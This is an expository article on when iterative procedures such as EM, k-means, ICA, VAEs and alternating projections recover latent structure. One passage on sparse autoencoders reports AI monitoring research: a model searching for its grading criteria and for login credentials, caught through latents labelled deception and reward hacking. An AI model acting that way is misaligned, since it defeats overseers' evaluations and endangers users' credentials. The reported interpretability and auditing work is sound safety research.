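# Convergence guarantees for iterative procedures that discover latent structure

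## What it means for a procedure to find a latent variable

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain a pattern in the observed data. Psychologists, for example, posit general intelligence because scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. In the simplest cases, the latent variable is a missing label. An ornithologist might have the wing lengths of several thousand birds from two subspecies but no record of which subspecies each bird belongs to.

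Suppose we have measured the wings of birds from two subspecies but don't know which subspecies each bird belongs to. If we knew, we could find the typical wing length of each subspecies by averaging, and if we knew the two typical lengths, we could make a fair guess at each bird's subspecies. Knowing neither, we can still pick two typical lengths at random, guess the subspecies from them, recompute the averages from those guesses, and repeat. A method like this, which improves one group of unknowns while holding the other fixed and then swaps, is called an alternating procedure. People who use such procedures want to know that they "converge", but the word can mean at least four different things.

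### Two groups with missing labels

A model, in the statistician's sense, is a recipe for generating data in which some numbers are still open. For the birds the recipe could run: toss a fair coin to choose a subspecies, then draw a wing length from that subspecies' bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). If both curves have the same known spread σ, the open numbers are the two means, μ₁ and μ₂, and the density of a wing length x is

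p(x) = ½ N(x; μ₁, σ²) + ½ N(x; μ₂, σ²),

where N(x; μ, σ²) is the height at x of a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The likelihood of a pair of means is the probability density that the recipe gives to the whole sample when the means take those values: multiply p(x) over all the birds or, more conveniently, add up the logarithms. Likelihood is the objective here, the number by which to judge one pair of means against another.

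The procedure has two steps. The first uses the current means to compute the probability that each bird belongs to each group. For example, with means at −1 and 1 (after subtracting the overall average) and σ = 1, a bird at 1 belongs to the upper group with probability 0.88. The second step moves each group's mean to the average of all the wing lengths, weighted by each bird's probability of belonging to that group. This is expectation–maximisation, or EM, and no round of it lowers the likelihood. A cruder relative, k-means, assigns each bird entirely to the group with the nearer mean.

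Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2016), in *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, determined where EM converges in this case from every possible starting point. They begin with the population version, which is the algorithm run on infinitely many samples and so without sampling noise. An infinite sample gives the overall average exactly, so one can subtract it, and the true means become μ and −μ. In one dimension the procedure has three fixed points (states that it leaves unchanged): μ, −μ and 0. Any positive first guess leads to μ and any negative one to −μ. Each of those half-lines is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the procedure reaches a given solution. A first guess of exactly 0 puts both means on the overall average. Every bird is then equally likely to belong to either group, so both weighted averages are 0 again and the guess doesn't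 change, but even a slight change to it would make the procedure move away from 0.

A local optimum is a solution that no small change can improve, and a global optimum is one that no change of any size can improve. Zero is neither, and in one dimension it is a local minimum of the likelihood. Both μ and −μ are global optima, and they differ only in which group is called "first". This kind of difference is a trivial symmetry, meaning a relabelling, sign flip or rescaling of latents that changes nothing of substance.

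### Four questions inside one word

Someone who asks whether a procedure converges to the right latent may be asking any of these:

1. Does the procedure settle?
2. Does it settle at the best value of its objective?
3. Is that best solution unique, up to trivial symmetry?
4. Does the solution correspond to anything real, such as a cause of the data or a variable that a neural network uses?

The two-Gaussian mixture is one of the most favorable cases. EM converges, it reaches the best likelihood from nearly every starting point, and the best pair of means is unique up to swapping the labels. Ornithologists still have to determine whether the two groups are subspecies, males and females, or young and old birds. In less favorable cases, EM may converge without reaching the best likelihood, or the best parameters may not be unique.

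Even showing that a procedure settles requires an argument. EM cannot cycle between better and worse solutions, because both of its steps move the same objective in the same direction. A procedure whose two steps have different objectives can cycle. Suppose that one step sets x equal to y and the other sets y equal to −x. Starting from x = 1, y becomes −1, x becomes −1, y becomes 1, and x becomes 1 again. The values repeat forever, even though each step meets its own objective exactly. Procedures that draw the latents at random never settle on a value; at most, the distribution of their state settles.

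A procedure can also converge to a poor solution. Suppose k-means is looking for two groups among four points at the corners of a rectangle four units wide and one unit high. It tries to minimize the sum of squared distances from each point to its group's mean. If the starting means are at the midpoints of the top and bottom edges, each corner is nearer to the mean on its own edge, and each mean is already the average of its two corners, so the procedure stops at once with a total of 16. Splitting the rectangle into left and right would give a total of 1. No small shift of the means lowers the total, so the top-and-bottom split is a spurious optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. EM has the same weakness on problems harder than the two-group one. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that statisticians have known since the early 1980s that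 EM may end up far from the best likelihood if it starts badly.

A higher likelihood does not always mean a better solution. If the bird model estimates the two groups' spreads as well as their means, one can place a mean exactly on a single bird and shrink that group's spread towards zero. The likelihood then grows without limit, so it has no maximum, and the solutions with enormous likelihood include a subspecies with only one member. This is one form of degenerate latent, a term that also covers latents that carry no information about the data and latents that never activate.

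Many solutions can share the best value. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of biased coin. Someone draws a coin, flips it once, records the result and puts it back. Heads come up half the time. The two kinds might land heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5, and all these pairs fit the record equally well. If EM starts at any pair that averages to one half, it stays there. It has settled at a global optimum, but its answer is the same as its starting guess. Even an infinite record of flips would not help. Flipping each coin twice before putting it back does help, because two heads then turn up 41% of the time for the first pair, 29% for the second and 25% for the third. The latent biases are now identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data determines them, up to swapping the two kinds. Only the data have changed, not the procedure,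 so uniqueness needs a separate proof from any proof about the algorithm.

Finally, the best solution can be unique even when the population has no real groups. Suppose wing lengths in a single, undivided population are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on some scale, and we run the population version of k-means with two means. If the boundary between the groups is at t, the means are t/2 and (1 + t)/2, and the new boundary, halfway between them, is (2t + 1)/4, which is half as far from the midpoint as t was. So from any start inside the interval, the boundary converges to ½ and the means to ¼ and ¾, and this is the only best solution apart from swapping the names. Yet the population does not contain two groups, and birds at 0.49 and 0.51 do not differ in any way that matters. A theorem about recovering groups usually assumes that the groups exist, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

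The word "real" needs more care inside a neural network, because a network can store a quantity without using it. Suppose a network's middle layer stores two numbers, a and b, and its output is 3a. A method that examines the middle layer may well find b, even though erasing b would not change the output. To learn whether the network uses a quantity, someone has to change that quantity and observe the output.

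### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, face all four questions at once. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and a single position in such a list (a neuron) often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey at length. The features then have to share the space, each with its own direction, and the directions overlap. To pull them apart, researchers look for a dictionary D, a set of directions or "atoms", such that every activation vector h is nearly a sum of a few atoms:

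h ≈ Dz,

where the code z records how much of each atom to use and consists mostly of zeros. Nobody knows D or z beforehand, which is the ornithologist's problem over again. Given the atoms one can look for the codes, and given the codes one can refit the atoms.

Conventional methods search for a new code for each activation vector, and that does not scale to modern language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that produces the code in one pass instead. Its encoder multiplies h by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and, in the plainest version, sets negative results to zero; what comes out is z, usually several times longer than h. Its decoder multiplies z by D to rebuild h. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together so that

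‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

is small on average over a large body of text. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second adds up the sizes of the code's entries, and a larger λ presses more of them to zero. Designers typically fix the length of every atom at one, since otherwise the rescaling symmetry would open a loophole: double an atom, halve its coefficient, and the rebuilt vector is the same while the penalty has fallen.

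That formula includes no term for meaning or for how the network later uses h. People or other language models name a latent afterwards, by looking through the passages on which it is most active and deciding what those passages have in common. Researchers then commonly interpret the latent as one of the network's own concepts.

Researchers use latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to investigate misbehaviour in AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, its report on pre-release testing, for the model Claude Mythos Preview. The company had trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and picked out latents that matched a prepared list of concepts, such as deception and reward hacking (gaming a task's score). It then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those on which one of these latents was more active than on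 99% of a comparison set. A model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and staff read the most worrying. In one, Claude Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria by which its task would be graded while a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems it found this way. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, uses SAE latents to study the mechanisms behind misaligned answers. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for uncovering hidden behaviours, includes an auditing agent that receives SAE latents along with written explanations of them.

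For such uses a good label is not enough, because, as Shi and colleagues put it, "a feature described well in words need not be used by the network". Barez and colleagues list three checks for use: whether removing the latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the matching behaviour, and whether its effect matches its label and nothing else. Anthropic ran interventions of this kind on early versions of the model and found that a latent's effect can differ from what its label suggests. In one transcript, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strongly amplifying the latent suppressed the search, often because the model stopped and refused, although the label suggests that amplification would make the search more likely. Pushing the latent the other way also suppressed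 the search, but the model then went about the task by ordinary means. Anthropic interprets such latents as encoding both the content of a forbidden act and a negative connotation. The intervention is decent evidence that the network uses this direction and that the label describes its role incompletely.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on natural language autoencoders to analyze the model's internals. In these autoencoders, one language model describes each activation in text, instead of a sparse code, and another rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the descriptions grow more informative over training. They also acknowledge that the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does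 not explicitly reward faithful explanation, so a good score still does not establish that the procedure has found a real variable.

Some researchers doubt that a second model is the right place to look. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are its legible parts. On that view, an SAE is a substitute for the network people should be studying. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and legible neurons alone would not show that SAE latents are unreal. A neuron with a convincing name would have to pass the same intervention tests as a latent with one.

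## When the data determine the latent variable

For each setting θ of its parameters, a model gives a distribution P_θ over the data that someone could observe. In the strict sense, the model is identifiable if different settings always give different distributions:

P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

Almost no model with latents passes this test, because swapping the names of two groups changes θ but not P_θ. Statisticians therefore choose a symmetry group G in advance and require only that whenever P_θ = P_θ′, some symmetry in G turns θ into θ′. A larger G makes the uniqueness theorem weaker. For a mixture of r groups, G usually contains the r! ways of reordering them, and the order doesn't matter. Other theorems leave more undetermined. For example, natural latents, which summarize what several observed variables have in common, are unique only up to a recoding of their values.

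The bag of coins flipped only once each fails even this weaker test, because biases of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same distribution of flips as 0.7 and 0.3. No algorithm can tell these two settings apart, however well it converges, because it has only the data as input and its output therefore has the same distribution under both. If it returns the first setting with probability 0.9 when the first is true, it does the same when the second is true, and is then right at most a tenth of the time. Separating the two requires an added assumption in the model or a different kind of data, such as a second flip of each coin.

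### Rotating Gaussian factors

Factor analysis is the psychologists' method for explaining many test scores by a few abilities. Its model is

x = As + n,

where x holds a person's scores, s holds the abilities (the factors), A records how strongly each test depends on each ability, and n is noise that is independent from test to test. The factors are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If the noise is Gaussian too, so are the scores, and their means and covariances fix their whole distribution. The means are zero and the covariances are

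Cov(x) = AAᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. Now take any rotation R, so that RRᵀ = I, and replace A by AR and s by Rᵀs. The new factors are again independent standard Gaussians, the product (AR)(Rᵀs) is still As, and

(AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ.

The distribution of the scores hasn't changed at all.

Suppose two verbal tests depend only on verbal ability and two mathematics tests only on mathematical ability, each with weight 1. If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, all four tests depend on the first factor with weight 0.71, and on the second with weight −0.71 for the verbal tests and 0.71 for the mathematics tests. A psychologist would probably call the first factor general ability and the second a leaning towards mathematics. The covariance between the two verbal tests is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and between a verbal and a mathematics test it is still 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.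 So we cannot tell from the scores whether people have two separate abilities or one general ability and a leaning.

Counting gives the same answer. With n tests, n factors and no noise, A has n² entries, but there are only n(n + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances. The difference, n(n − 1)/2, is the number of angles needed to describe a rotation in n dimensions.

As with the coins, EM's answer here depends on its starting guess. Rotating the starting guess for A by R rotates every later guess by R too, including the last. When there are fewer factors than tests, the data can still determine the subspace that the factors span, which may be enough for someone who only wants to compress the scores.

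### Independent sources that are not Gaussian

Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the rotational ambiguity by assuming that the independent sources are non-Gaussian instead of Gaussian. The model is x = As, where A is an invertible square matrix and s contains the sources. In the usual example, several people speak in a room with as many microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices.

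Two independent sources spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, whose coordinates depend on each other because when one is at its extreme, the other must be zero. Only quarter turns of the square keep the coordinates independent, and those just swap the sources or flip their signs. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any turn. Cardoso (2020) compares the two cases in lecture slides, under the heading that Gaussianity "makes you blind".

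The general result follows from a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Suppose multiplying the recordings by a matrix B gives independent outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the sources, with weights given by a row of BA. If a column of BA had two nonzero entries, one source would appear in two independent outputs and would have to be Gaussian. So when no source is Gaussian, each column has a single nonzero entry, and because BA is invertible, these entries lie in different rows. Each output is therefore one source, rescaled. The result also holds when exactly one source is Gaussian, because a rotation can mix sources and keep them independent only if at least two of them are Gaussian.

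Restoring independence is therefore enough to undo the mixing. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defines the method as a search for the linear transformation whose outputs depend on each other least.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a shorter proof, for smooth densities, that makes it clearer why the Gaussian is the exception. First rescale everything so that A is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The logarithm of a joint density of independent variables is a sum of one-variable functions, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. If both s and x = As have independent entries, it follows that the matrix

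ADAᵀ

is diagonal at every point, where D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log densities. The log density of a standard Gaussian is a parabola, with second derivative −1 everywhere. Then D = −I, and ADAᵀ = −I for any rotation A, so the condition rules nothing out. For every other density the second derivative varies, and one can find a point where the entries of D all differ. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, up to order and sign, so A can do no more than reorder the sources and flip their signs.

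Algorithms can use the central limit theorem to find the sources. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the sources are the directions in which the recordings are least Gaussian. In time series, algorithms can also use other properties, such as changes in the sources' variance over time. Dictionary learning, the search for atoms and sparse codes, is close to ICA with noise and more sources than recordings, but its uniqueness theorems rely on sparsity.

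### Nonlinear mixing

Most data are not weighted sums of their sources. A photograph, for example, depends nonlinearly on the position of a lamp. The natural generalization is x = f(s), where the sources s are still independent and f is any smooth, invertible function. In this setting, independence is not enough to identify the sources, and the remaining ambiguity is much larger than a rotation.

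Take people's heights and weights. Replace each person's weight by their percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of height, and together the two numbers give back the weight. Height and percentile therefore qualify as a pair of independent sources. But we could have started from weight and computed height percentiles, or started from any smooth combination of the two, and each choice gives another pair. In symbols the second source is

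z = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

a construction that Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to Darmois in 1952. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) draws the absurd conclusion that, on independence alone, any observed variable could count as a source. Assuming non-Gaussian sources doesn't help, because one can stretch the scale of z until it has whatever distribution the model requires. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on f there are always infinitely many solutions, and constructed whole families of them.

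The same problem arose again in deep learning, with variational autoencoders (VAEs). In a VAE, a decoder network turns latents, drawn from a fixed simple distribution called the prior, into data, and an encoder network estimates the latents behind each data point. Many researchers hoped that suitably modified VAEs would learn "disentangled" latents, such as one coordinate for an object's position and another for its color. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the data alone cannot guarantee this. For any prior with two or more independent latents, there are infinitely many ways to scramble the latents so that every new one depends on every old one while their joint distribution stays the same. One way is to transform each latent to make it Gaussian, rotate the latents together, and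 then reverse the first transformation. A decoder that first undoes the scrambling produces exactly the same data.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. They found no score computable without labels that reliably identified the good runs. When they applied the settings that had worked best on one data set and metric to another, those settings did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

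Runs with different seeds could also differ because some of them stop at spurious optima, so the experiment does not measure non-identifiability directly. The theorem covers arbitrary generating processes, which leaves open that real images have some structure the right method could exploit, as Locatello and colleagues say. It does rule out getting disentangled latents without assuming such structure. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) also bases its definition of identifiability for SAEs on disagreement between runs.

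Observing an additional variable can restore uniqueness. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) assume that each data point comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, the recording time or the laboratory that produced it. The latents are independent given u, and their distributions change with u, while f stays the same. This is like hearing the same speakers through the same distorting equipment on several days, with each speaker louder on some days than others.

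The core of the proof is a subtraction, which Hyvärinen and colleagues lay out for a simple case. Write g for the inverse of f, so that sᵢ = gᵢ(x). In environment u the log density of the data is

log p_u(x) = Σᵢ [bᵢ(gᵢ(x)) + λᵢ(u) qᵢ(gᵢ(x))] + log |det J_g(x)| + c(u).

Here qᵢ is a fixed function of the i-th latent, for example its square, and λᵢ(u) is the only part of that latent's distribution that the environment changes, apart from the normalizing constant c(u). The determinant accounts for the way g stretches space, and it is what makes nonlinear problems so hard. But it doesn't depend on u. Subtract the same equation for a reference environment u₀, and the determinant cancels along with every bᵢ:

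log p_u(x) − log p_u₀(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)] qᵢ(gᵢ(x)) + constant.

The left side contains only distributions of observed data. With n latents and n + 1 environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways, we have n independent linear equations for the n quantities qᵢ(sᵢ). Any two models that fit the data must therefore agree on these quantities up to a linear transformation. Under further conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues reduce this transformation to a reordering.

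The symmetries that remain are larger than in linear ICA. If the environment changes only the variance of a latent, qᵢ is the square, and the theorem guarantees recovery of the latent's square but not its sign. If the latents are Gaussian and the environment shifts only their means, the rotation ambiguity returns. In a simulation designed to meet the theorem's assumptions, with five latents and 40 environments of 1,000 points each, the method's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while ordinary VAEs and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that the VAE recovers the latents, but only with infinite data, an encoder flexible enough to represent the true posterior, and training that reaches the global optimum. They later withdrew a claim that the theory extends to discrete data, after finding an error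 in the proof.

How much data is needed is a newer question. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the earlier results with auxiliary variables hold only as the sample grows to infinity, so they give practitioners no guidance on sample size. Other researchers restrict f instead of adding u, for instance to piecewise linear functions or functions in which each latent influences only a few observed variables. Such restrictions can easily be too strong. For example, requiring the matrix of derivatives of f to be orthogonal everywhere leaves only linear functions.

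### Hidden classes

When the latent variable is a category, algebra can often show whether the data determine it. Suppose doctors have J imperfect tests for a disease and no certain diagnosis. A patient has the disease with probability π. Test j is positive with probability aⱼ in patients who have the disease and bⱼ in those who don't, and the tests are independent within each group. That makes 1 + 2J unknowns. The data are the frequencies of the 2ᴶ possible patterns of results, which give 2ᴶ − 1 equations because the frequencies add up to one. Two tests give 3 equations for 5 unknowns, so if any combination of prevalence and accuracy fits the data, infinitely many do. Three tests give 7 equations for 7 unknowns.

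Equal counts don't prove that the solution is unique, but here we can find it. Let dⱼ = aⱼ − bⱼ be how well test j separates the two groups. Let Cᵢⱼ be the covariance of tests i and j, and T the average product of all three tests' deviations from their means. A short calculation gives

Cᵢⱼ = π(1 − π) dᵢdⱼ and T = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d₁d₂d₃,

and therefore

T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π)).

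Everything on the left side is observable. If the left side equals 2.25, for example, then π is 0.2 or 0.8, and these two answers differ only in which group we call diseased. The covariances then give the dⱼ, and the tests' overall positive rates give the aⱼ and bⱼ. So three tests identify the model up to a swap of labels, even if no patient's true diagnosis is known.

The division fails if a covariance is zero. For example, if the first test is useless (d₁ = 0), then C₁₂ and C₁₃ are zero, and the doctors effectively have only two tests.

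A theorem that Kruskal proved in the 1970s extends this to r classes and three observed variables with any finite number of values. For each variable j, write down a matrix whose rows are its distributions in the r classes. The Kruskal rank Iⱼ of this matrix is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. If every class has positive probability and

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

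the distribution of the three variables determines all the parameters, up to the order of the classes. For the medical tests, each matrix has the rows (aⱼ, 1 − aⱼ) and (bⱼ, 1 − bⱼ), and its rank is 2 exactly when aⱼ and bⱼ differ. The condition then reads 2 + 2 + 2 ≥ 6, so it holds when all three tests are informative and fails when one is useless.

In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) apply the theorem to more than three variables by bundling them into three groups and treating each group as one variable with many values. They find that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 binary variables are enough for r classes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so three classes need at most five. Four are too few, even though they give 15 equations for 14 unknowns. Goodman had found that the distributions this model can produce fill only 13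 dimensions, so infinitely many settings of the unknowns share the same distribution.

The five-variable guarantee holds "generically", meaning that the parameter settings that break it all satisfy some polynomial equation, like d₁ = 0, and together take up zero volume in the space of settings. Parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution would break the guarantee with probability zero. Allman and colleagues use this to explain why people could use mixtures of binary variables for decades, apparently without trouble, for example to classify bacteria, even though these mixtures fail the strict definition of identifiability.

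In practice, parameters close to an exception can be nearly impossible to estimate, because an almost useless test makes a covariance almost zero and dividing by it magnifies the sampling noise. The theory also assumes that the number of classes is known. If someone fits three classes to a population that has two, the true distribution corresponds to settings that split one class into two identical classes, in any proportion. These settings are all exceptions, and they arise from fitting too many classes rather than by coincidence. Over-parameterised models, which have more latents than the true model, can therefore fall outside a generic guarantee.

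### Mixtures of bell curves

Bell curves are easier to separate than coins. In 1963 Teicher proved that a finite mixture of one-dimensional Gaussians determines the number of components and the weight, mean and spread of each, up to their order. One way to see it is to look at the average of eᵗˣ, which for a mixture with weights wₖ is

Σₖ wₖ exp(μₖt + σₖ²t²/2).

As t grows, the term for the component with the largest spread outgrows all the others (among equal spreads, the one with the largest mean). If two mixtures have the same distribution, their fastest-growing terms must therefore agree in spread, mean and weight. Subtracting that term from both and repeating the argument matches the remaining components one by one. This argument doesn't work for mixtures of coins flipped once. Allman and colleagues also cite a later result of Teicher's, which shows that identifiability for one variable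 implies identifiability for many independent variables, and vice versa. This result explains why mixtures of several binary variables fail the strict definition.

The theorem requires a finite mixture, because a Gaussian with variance 2 is also an infinite mixture of Gaussians with variance 1 whose means follow a bell curve. It also requires the components to be truly Gaussian, since two Gaussians will often fit a single lopsided population better than one.

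### Posterior collapse

VAEs can fail in a characteristic way called posterior collapse, where the trained encoder outputs the prior for every data point. The posterior is the distribution of the latent variable given the data. The decoder can still produce good data when this happens.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, tie it to identifiability with one application of Bayes' rule:

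p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x).

The posterior p(z | x) equals the prior p(z) exactly when the probability of the data is the same for every value of the latent variable, so that p(x | z) = p(x). The latent variable is then called non-identifiable. This is narrower than the non-identifiability of a whole model because it concerns one data set and one setting of the parameters.

Their main example is a VAE that picks one of two clusters, draws a point from that cluster's Gaussian, and passes the point through a very flexible decoder. They fit it to 5,000 samples from a process with two well-separated clusters. One parameter setting that maximizes the likelihood reproduces the two clusters. Another gives both clusters the same Gaussian, so the decoder alone produces the shape of the data. This setting fits equally well, but the cluster label has no effect on the output. The likelihood therefore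 does not distinguish the true latent from a degenerate one, and even a perfect optimizer could return either.

Other researchers blame the fitting procedure. According to Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the approximate posterior in VAEs, which makes it inefficient to store information in the latents. Dai and colleagues point to local optima in the training of deep networks. Lucas and colleagues found bad local optima even in probabilistic principal component analysis, a linear model, with no approximation involved. Yacoby and colleagues combine the two views, arguing that when several settings fit equally well, the approximation can favor an undesirable one.

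These accounts are more compatible than they may appear. Bayes' rule describes the collapsed state but not how training reaches it, and when a good and a degenerate setting tie, something about the procedure must determine which one is chosen. Wang and colleagues also concede that an overly restrictive approximation can collapse when the exact posterior does not, a case their theorem doesn't cover. Their best evidence that the approximation is not always the cause comes from a linear model with two latents, which they fitted by random sampling rather than with the approximation. As they raised the noise, the data depended less on the latents, and at a noise level of 1.5 the posterior collapsed.

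Their remedy is a decoder that, by construction, gives a different distribution of data for each value of the latent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the share of latents that varied from one picture to the next rose from 0.1 with an ordinary VAE to 1.0, and on a set of Yahoo texts it rose from zero to 0.8. The fit improved on the pictures and stayed about the same on the texts, though training took considerably more computation. The guarantee covers only collapse. The parameters of the new model may still not be identifiable, so two successful fits can find different informative latents.

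## Alternating projections and alternating minimisation

Identifiability determines which answers the data allow, but not whether an alternating procedure reaches one of them. That second question is easiest to study as geometry. Suppose we want a point that lies in both of two sets, A and B, and that for either set alone we can easily find the point nearest to our current one. We can then move to the nearest point of A, from there to the nearest point of B, and repeat. Each move is a projection, so the method is called alternating projections.

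### Two lines and a piece of string

Let A and B be two lines that cross at the origin at an angle θ. From a point on A at distance r from the origin, the perpendicular to B lands at distance r cos θ. Projecting back onto A multiplies the distance by cos θ again, so each full cycle multiplies the error by cos²θ. This factor is ¼ at 60° but 0.992 at 5°, where reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 600 cycles.

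Ginat (2018), in *The Method of Alternating Projections*, describes a trick of Burkholder's that uses this method to divide a string into equal thirds. You attach two paperclips anywhere on the string, fold the right end over to the left clip, slide the right clip to the fold, and unfold. Then you do the same from the other end. If the clips divide the string into lengths x, y and z, the first fold makes y and z equal and the second makes x and y equal. The folds are projections onto the planes y = z and x = y, which meet at 60°. The error therefore shrinks by a factor of four per cycle, and on a one-meter string three cycles bring the left clip to within 1.1 centimeters of the one-third mark.

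Von Neumann proved that for any two closed subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional analogues through the origin), the iterates converge to the shared point nearest to the start. In 1962 Halperin extended this to any number of subspaces visited in a fixed rotation. For two subspaces, the speed depends on the angle θ between them, measured after removing the directions they share. *Characterizing Arbitrarily Slow Convergence in the Method of Alternating Projections* (Bauschke, Deutsch and Hundal, 2007) sets out the known results for this case. After n cycles, the worst-case error relative to the length of the starting vector is exactly cos²ⁿ⁻¹θ. The exponent is 2n−1 rather than 2n because the first projection does nothing if the start is already on the first subspace. In infinitely many dimensions, θ can be zero even when the subspaces share only the origin. In that case the method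 still converges from every start, but for any sequence of numbers that falls to zero, however slowly, there is a start whose error never drops below it.

### Convex sets that share many points, or none

A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. In 1965 Bregman proved that alternating projections converge for closed convex sets that have a point in common. Unlike with subspaces, the limit need not be the shared point nearest to the start. Let A be the points with y ≤ 0 and B the points with x + y ≤ 0. From (1, 2), projecting onto A gives (1, 0), and projecting that onto B gives (½, −½). The procedure stops there because the point lies in both sets, but the shared point nearest to (1, 2) is the origin. Other starts can give other limits, much as EM kept whatever pair of coin biases it began with. Dykstra's variant, which stores a correction from each projection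 and applies it in the next cycle, returns the shared point nearest to the start, though this point can still vary with the start when the sets share more than one.

If the sets have no point in common, we can at best find a pair of points, one in each set, at the smallest possible distance. The review *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018) credits the main result to Cheney and Goldstein in 1959. Any point that a full cycle of projections leaves unchanged is a point of one set closest to the other, and the iterates converge to such a point if, for instance, one set is bounded and finite-dimensional.

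A gap between the sets can even make alternating projections converge in finitely many steps. Let A be the horizontal axis and B the wedge y ≥ |x| + 1, whose tip is one unit above the axis. From x = 7 on the axis, the next iterates on A are 3, 1 and 0, where the procedure stops. If we lower the wedge until its tip touches the axis, they are 3.5, 1.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 0 without reaching it. *Infeasibility and error bound imply finite convergence of alternating projections* (2020) proves finite convergence more generally, for disjoint sets whose separation grows steadily enough away from their closest points.

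But a nearest pair may not exist. The region above the curve y = 1/x, for positive x, gets arbitrarily close to the horizontal axis without touching it. In such cases the iterates run off to infinity, sometimes very slowly. Starting at x = 1 on the axis, they reach only about x = 45 after a million cycles, and each cycle then adds roughly 0.00001. A program that stops when its steps become small would wrongly report convergence.

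In infinitely many dimensions, Bregman's theorem guarantees only weak convergence. Roughly, each coordinate settles, but the distance to the limit need not shrink to zero. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …) converge weakly to zero although all of them have length 1. In 2004 Hundal constructed a half-space and a convex cone for which alternating projections behave this way. Bauschke and Tran (2026), in *A family of alternating projection examples whose Cesàro means fail to converge strongly*, give a simpler family of examples. Their cone consists of rays that approach a flat hyperplane very quickly, with rays far apart in the sequence almost perpendicular to each other. Each cycle carries the iterate from one ray to a later one, and the iterate loses so little length each time that its length never shrinks to zero, even in the limit. Averaging the iterates doesn't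 produce ordinary convergence either. In finite dimensions weak and ordinary convergence are the same, so this problem doesn't arise when fitting a model with finitely many parameters.

### Sets that are not convex

The sets that matter for latent variables are often not convex. For example, the vectors in the plane with at most one nonzero entry form a cross made of the two axes, and the only one on the line y = 1 is (0, 1). Starting from (0.5, 0), alternating projections moves to (0.5, 1) on the line and then to (0, 1), the nearest point of the cross. Starting from (5, 0), it moves to (5, 1) and then back to (5, 0), so it alternates between these two points, a distance of 1 apart, and never reaches (0, 1).

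So a theorem for nonconvex sets usually has to assume a start near a solution. It also has to assume something about how the sets meet. Call a direction v normal to a set X at a point z if z is the nearest point of X to z + tv for some t > 0, or if v is a limit of such directions at points of X approaching z. Two sets X and Y meet transversally at z if no nonzero v is normal to X there while −v is normal to Y:

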